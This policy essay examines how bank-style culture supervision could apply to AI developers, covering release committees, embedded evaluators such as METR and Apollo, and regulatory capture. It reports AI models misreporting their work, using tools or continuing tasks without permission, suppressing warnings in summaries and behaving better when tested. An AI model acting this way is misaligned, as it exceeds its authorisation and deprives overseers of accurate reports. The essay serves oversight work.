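The nearest real case is OpenAI's cancellation in September 2026 of the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help but worse in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra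 launch over safety flaws*.

OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns, so bad news did reach the people who could act on it. These reports do not explain how long that took or whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway. An examiner would want to know both, because a company that stops one release after a long internal argument may not stop the next.

The company, model and people in this example are invented. A developer has built a model that handles long tasks much better than its previous one and passes the safety tests on help with making weapons. But in 2,000 simulated office tasks, it used a tool without permission 60 times, compared with 20 for the old model. Company policy requires each new model to be "no less safe overall" than the last, but nobody has defined that phrase.

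A release committee of seven people decides to let a few hundred business customers use the model first. It meets again a month later to decide on a general release. OpenAI also released Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In this example, a supervisor has the legal right to enter and examines both of the committee's decisions.

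The examiners ask for the committee's minutes and papers, as DNB would. They also ask for the test plans, the full results, every draft of the risk assessment and the messages in which staff discussed it. A psychologist notices that a paragraph on unauthorised tool use was cut to one line before the committee saw it. A specialist in testing models judges whether that line was still accurate and whether the company had left out an important test. The specialist also checks whether the company chose its pass marks before or after seeing the results.

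The team then interviews the committee members, the head of testing, the product manager and the engineers who ran the tests. It interviews people further down the company than DNB usually does, because those who know most about a model may work several levels below the committee. A psychologist and a technical specialist conduct each interview together. They can ask many of DNB's standard questions unchanged, such as whose vote was decisive and whether people distinguished facts from assumptions. DNB also asks whether a board has ever let an opportunity go because it did not fit the firm's policy or values. OpenAI could give GPT-6.1 Astra as an example, but nobody at the invented company can think of one.

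Two examiners, one of them technical, attend the committee's second meeting. They record three behaviours:

1. When the head of testing mentions the 60 cases, the product manager says "that's noise" and the chair moves on to the launch date. Nobody asks for the figures.
2. The engineer who read the logs of those cases is in the room, but nobody asks her to speak and she stays silent.
3. The chair reads out the launch date before asking for objections. Nobody answers, and the committee approves the release.

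A psychologist could record all three behaviours alone, but might mistake the first for efficient chairing. The technical examiner knows that a rise from 20 to 60 cases in 2,000 tasks is very unlikely to be chance, and can therefore tell that the committee has accepted a false statement. The psychologist is better placed to find out why the head of testing, who knew the figures, did not correct it. In a second interview, he admits that colleagues had called him an obstacle during the previous launch.

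DNB largely ignores the subject of the meetings it observes, which would be hard to defend if an observer could see that a committee was about to release a dangerous model because of a mistake. The supervisor should tell the company beforehand that its observers will report urgent dangers to officials who can delay a release, even if this makes people more guarded.

The examiners write in their finding that the committee approved a general release without checking the figures behind a warning or hearing from the engineer who had studied it. They don't call the company complacent or say that the release was wrong. The company can contest the finding, for example by proving that committee members had discussed the engineer's analysis the day before. DNB would probably put the case in its middle category, orange.

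The supervisor lets the company decide how to change but sets some minimum requirements. Before the next tests, the committee must write down which results would stop a release and hear from whoever studied the worst cases. DNB gives firms in the orange category a medium-term period to improve, but this company might replace the model in that time, so the supervisor makes the next release the deadline. The supervisor's technical staff repeat the tool-use tests.

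The supervisor also asks each member to predict how often the model will exceed its permissions in real use. It can then compare the predictions with what happens, to check the committee's judgement as well as how it conducts its discussions. This works only for fairly common faults. If a release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, a committee that ignored the danger would almost always appear to have been right.

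| Step | Does it work at an AI developer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening meeting and self-assessments | Yes, unchanged | They concern trust and how people see their own conduct |
| Study of documents | With technical staff | A psychologist may not notice that a test is missing |
| Interviews | With technical staff, but not if AI agents did the work | Examiners have to follow engineers' answers, and an agent's account may be false |
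| Observation of a meeting | With technical staff, but not if people decide elsewhere | Examiners have to recognise a false statement and see the real discussion |
| Challenge by colleagues | With outside technical specialists | Someone has to question how the team read the test results |
| Feedback and follow-up | With technical staff | A company may improve its meetings without making its models safer |

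### Decisions in chat channels

Supervisors learn little from observing a meeting if the members have already agreed in a chat channel. DNB has seen something similar at financial firms, where small groups settled matters in advance and left other directors less well informed, and it treats this as bad practice. At an AI developer, though, written discussion may be the normal way to work, and it could include more people than a meeting would.

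Examiners could then read the messages instead. Messages have some advantages over a meeting, because people wrote them before they knew which decision a supervisor would examine, and each has a time and an author. But examiners can't see posture or hear hesitation. Someone who doesn't reply to a proposal may agree, be afraid to object or be asleep. Examiners would have to ask, and the person might not remember. Once staff learn that supervisors read the channel, they may discuss sensitive subjects by phone.

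### Work done by AI agents

AI agents pose a harder problem. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Suppose that in the invented case an agent had run the tests, drafted the risk assessment and cut the paragraph on tool use to one line. Examiners could not ask a person why the warning was shortened. They could ask the agent, but its answer might be false, as GPT-6.1 Astra's accounts of its work sometimes were. DNB's ideas about group dynamics and mindset come from research on people, and nobody knows how well they apply to a group of agents.

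Technical staff could instead give the same agent 100 sets of test results, each containing a serious warning, and count how many warnings appeared in its summaries. If 30 were missing, the company would have a measurable problem with passing on bad news. A supervisor could not make a board repeat the same decision 100 times. However, the agent might recognise the experiment and behave better than usual, as models sometimes do in safety tests.

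Psychologists would still be useful, because people decide what to delegate and how closely to check it. Examiners could ask who had approved the use of the agent and when anyone last overruled it. DNB's methods could also help them find out whether managers had stopped reading the underlying results because the summaries were usually good.

Some important uses of AI may involve no release meeting, for example when a developer uses a new model for its own research. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei also wants the law to require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Either measure would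 help examiners by creating a point at which someone had to decide and give reasons.

### The skills an examining team would need

DNB's team included specialists in organisational and social psychology, law, business administration, governance and change management. One examiner had been a regional managing director at a Dutch bank, another a company lawyer in banking, and the head of the team had supervised large insurers. Psychologists who examined a bank's board could therefore ask a colleague whether what they had heard made financial sense.

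A supervisor of AI developers would need to replace that knowledge of finance with knowledge of how AI systems are tested, secured and released. For the invented case, a team of five might be enough: two organisational psychologists, a specialist in testing models, a security engineer and someone who had managed releases at a technology company. The security engineer would judge whether the tool use could have led to a break-in. The former release manager would know how teams behave in the last week before a launch and which documents they tend to write afterwards. A lawyer could advise several teams at once.

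A supervisor would find it difficult to recruit technical staff, partly because developers pay well. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators, so there may also be no recognised qualification to look for, and the supervisor would then have to judge candidates by their work.

The technical specialists might also dominate the team. A psychologist who understood little about AI could defer to a well-known researcher, just as the invented committee deferred to its product manager. DNB keeps its behavioural team separate from the supervisors who deal with firms day to day, so that the team can challenge them. An AI supervisor could similarly have the psychologists and technical staff write down their conclusions separately before comparing them. The technical staff may also disagree with one another, because there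 is no agreed measure of model safety. The team should report any such disagreement to the company instead of settling on a compromise that none of them believes.

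## Would outside assessors see enough and stay independent?

A supervisor would struggle to hire people who can test AI models, but a few nonprofits and small companies already employ them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let some of these people in as embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to some of its systems and staff. They are AI's closest equivalent to the examiners who work full time at large American banks, with the main difference being that the developers invited them.

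### METR at Anthropic

In September Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei named embedded bank supervisors as a precedent, in a passage that *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

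The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The team members are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work with other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

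METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and practices at Anthropic, which cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers published, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval.

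Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it. Clubic notes that Anthropic admitted the parallel is imperfect.

In an earlier METR project, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Between August and October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

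Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic also benefits from the secrecy. The project began before the embedded arrangement and had looser terms, under which Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know which evidence they cannot check.

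### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Amodei's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. The blogger thezvi called all four good choices but pointed out that each has a narrow task.

| Assessor | Task | Notable limit |
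|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
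| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models to monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics object most to the limits on talking to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of an assessor's team.

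Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company dismissed him and two other safety researchers. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has a grievance, but he also knows better than most people what outside investigators need. OpenAI apparently dismissed the three over how they had shared information while working with outsiders, according to thezvi. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

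OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they would have "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is right about the standards, but their absence does not explain the limits, because Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It accepted narrower access less than two months later, perhaps because some access is better than none.

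### How they compare with bank examiners

| | Bank supervision | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
| Who chooses the assessor | The state | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Staff | 15 to 20 from the Federal Reserve at each of the eight largest American groups in 2014 | Six | Six from Apollo, plus smaller or undisclosed teams |
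| Access to the board | Examiners can question directors, and DNB and the ECB observe meetings | None announced | None announced |
| Publication | Findings on a single bank are usually secret | No veto, but set redactions | Terms differ between assessors |
| Sanctions | Lower ratings, orders, extra capital, removal of executives | Publicity | Publicity |

American law lets a national bank examiner look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. METR has to rely on Anthropic's continued consent. Gyges objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. He wrote in mid-September, before Anthropic published its terms, but his objection still applies under them. Anthropic would get bad publicity if it expelled METR after a critical report. Whether that would deter Anthropic depends on how much was at stake.

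The power to choose an assessor matters as much as the power to dismiss it. American banks once had some choice of supervisor because they could change their type of licence. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from the institutions it oversaw, received 12 to 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual alone. Senate investigators later found that it had been reluctant to act against the bank, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the agency in 2010. An AI developer that can choose among assessors has similar power over them, even if it doesn't pay them.

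The staffing comparison is less clear. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that Anthropic's own comparison with banks worked against it. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. But banks are much bigger. JPMorgan Chase had about 240,000 employees in 2014, so a team of 20 would have had one examiner for every 12,000. Anthropic would need 72,000 employees for METR's team of six to have the same ratio, and it has far fewer. However, other regulators also had staff at JPMorgan, and AI agents produce far more records than the same number of people would.

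The assessors' one clear advantage over bank examiners is that they can publish their findings. The public learned in November that a critical outside team believed Anthropic's research was accelerating, while Dutch depositors cannot find out what DNB's psychologists thought of ING's board. But an assessor cannot delay a model's release, so publicity is the only pressure it can apply.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before a report is published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning, which nobody outside the company could exploit.

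### Does any assessor examine management?

Neither company has announced that an assessor will study how its executives make decisions or respond to disagreement. All four assessors at OpenAI are studying models, training or tests. thezvi complains that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a check Amodei had described as part of the job. The closest plan is a second assessment, which Transluce hopes to carry out in early 2027, of how test results affect decisions to release a model. An examiner from DNB would also start with that question.

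METR's work at Anthropic could go further because it covers the company's practices. Six people who spend months in an office will also learn things that aren't in any document, such as whom engineers are afraid to contradict. But METR's staff are specialists in AI, and nothing suggests that psychologists will join them. They may notice that a warning had no effect but be unable to find out why.

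Apollo's terms would rule out most of DNB's method. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Requiring confirmation is a sensible precaution against error when an engineer describes how a test works. But if an engineer says she was afraid to report a bad result, there would often be no other evidence, so Apollo could publish her account only if OpenAI confirmed a criticism of itself. Apollo must also involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches it, which would reveal to managers who had come forward. Few employees would trust an assessor under these conditions.

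METR had proposed better terms the day before Anthropic's announcement. According to CNA, METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly and disclose any limits on access. Private interviews would put little burden on a developer and would help an assessor learn about the developer's culture more than any other single change.

### How supervisors come to share a firm's outlook

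Access also creates a danger, since people who spend every day inside a company may start to think like its staff. Regulatory capture can be material, where officials expect to gain something such as a well-paid job or continued fees, or cultural, where they come to see matters as the industry does without expecting any gain. James Kwak, an American law professor, has described how cultural capture can happen because people tend to adopt the views of those they identify with, those they consider higher in status, and those they know socially.

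The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found signs of cultural capture among its own staff. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised large banks. Beim interviewed about two dozen staff in 2009. They described excessive deference to banks and a fear of contradicting their own superiors. One said they saw capture set in within their first three weeks on the job. The review was in effect a culture examination of a supervisor, and Beim found much the same habits that DNB finds on weak boards. He recommended that the New York Fed hire people who would ask awkward questions and encourage them to do so.

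Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and refused to change her view when her superiors disagreed. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She later released secret recordings in which colleagues seemed anxious not to offend the bank. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her over her findings, and a judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on whether the findings were correct. The case alone proves little about regulatory capture, but it suggests that hiring independent people is not enough if their managers haven't changed.

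In January 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Large Bank Supervision* that the OCC's policies reduced the risk of capture but had gaps, including incomplete records of how examiners had reached some decisions. Without such records, nobody can later tell whether an examiner dropped a criticism because the bank produced new evidence or because it complained. The auditors checked the OCC's safeguards and did not try to prove that banks had captured it.

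Evidence is mixed on material capture, in which regulators favour banks in the hope of personal gain, such as a future job. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators from their published CVs. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what one would expect if banks were rewarding leniency. The researchers thought banks were more likely paying for knowledge of complicated rules. This makes corruption seem less of a concern, but an examiner who hopes to work for a bank may still want to be liked there.

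Embedded assessors face both kinds of pressure. METR does not accept payment for assessing risks, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though developers have given it free access to their models. But an assessor's reputation depends on access that few companies can grant, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that many METR staff would fail the standards of independence that the law sets for accountants. This may be true, but AI safety is a small field, and a rule that excluded everyone with friends at a developer might leave nobody competent to do the work.

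Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture for the assessment, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Financial auditors must follow similar rules, and AI developers could adopt this one at once.

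### Remedies

The most direct remedy for capture is to narrow the pay gap that worries Wills. American bank regulators pay above the normal government scale and fund themselves largely without annual appropriations from Congress. An AI supervisor could do the same, but it could not match what a leading developer offers its best researchers. It would have to attract people who care about the work or want a few years' experience of it. If it charged developers fees, the law should set the amounts and prevent developers from choosing their supervisor, to avoid repeating the mistake made with thrift supervision.

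Legislators can also restrict where officials work after they leave. In the United States, a senior examiner of a large bank may not work for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A year is a long time in AI, and researchers who expect their knowledge to go out of date may refuse to become assessors. A shorter ban that applied only to the company a person had examined would deter fewer of them.

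Rotation deals better with cultural capture. The OCC moves the heads of its large-bank teams to different banks every few years, before they become too attached to one. But each new head has to learn how the bank works, and understanding the bank was the main reason for having a dedicated team. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so staff would soon have been assigned to all of them. They might avoid loyalty to one company but still absorb assumptions common to the industry, for example that a six-month delay is unthinkable.

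Someone from outside should therefore question the team's conclusions, as happens at DNB. An AI supervisor could invite nuclear inspectors or aviation investigators, who would not know what AI researchers consider normal. They would miss technical points, but they might ask why engineers continued a test after seeing something they could not explain.

The narrow remit that Wills proposes would also make capture easier to detect, because outsiders can see when an agency with one clear task stops doing it. Culture is hard to fit into a narrow remit because it affects everything a company does. A supervisor could limit this problem by examining only how people handle warnings about severe risks.

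The easiest remedy follows from the auditors' criticism of the OCC. Examiners should record each preliminary finding, who objected to it and, if they changed or dropped it, why. An inspector general could read these records even if the public could not, and the agency could publish how many findings it withdrew after developers complained. Examiners might write down fewer doubts as a result, as bankers sometimes do when they know a supervisor will read their files. Even so, a supervisor that expects developers to record dissent should also record dissent among its own examiners.

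None of these measures would guarantee a supervisor's independence. The most useful are probably independent funding, outside challenge and good records, because they do not depend on officials resisting pressure from their friends.

### What the law lets officials see

The European Union comes closest to asking about culture. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the evaluation may include access to the source code. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

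The code of practice that accompanies the Act's rules on general-purpose models covers culture, although the rules themselves do not mention it. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those who sign its chapter on safety and security promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's indicators of such a culture include leaders who set the right tone, staff who can challenge decisions about severe risks, pay that doesn't reward excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta has not.

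The Commission could therefore reasonably ask a signatory for its survey results, or for evidence of what happened after employees used an internal reporting channel. Many bank supervisors rely on this kind of off-site information. The Commission would still have no explicit right to observe a release committee, and a company could satisfy much of the promise with a well-written policy. The Commission can also talk to a developer about its internal procedures before asking for access to a model, and an official could use that discussion to ask who last stopped a launch.

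California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the internal governance they use to put the framework into practice. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

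The Californian law also protects employees responsible for managing such risks if they report a danger. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and tell directors about the reports at least every quarter. A record of those reports and managers' responses would be strong evidence of a developer's culture, but the law does not require the company to send it to the state. The attorney general could demand it during an investigation, though investigations usually start after something has gone wrong.

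Mandatory audits would give outsiders an earlier look. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Auditors who check whether a company follows its own framework need to see minutes, test results and decisions to release models. They could find out that a safety committee never met, but unless the law also guaranteed private interviews, they would be less likely to learn that committee members were afraid to object.

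New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's supervisor of banks and insurers. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, so the office will work mainly from documents at first. However, the department's existing supervisors already know how to question a board.
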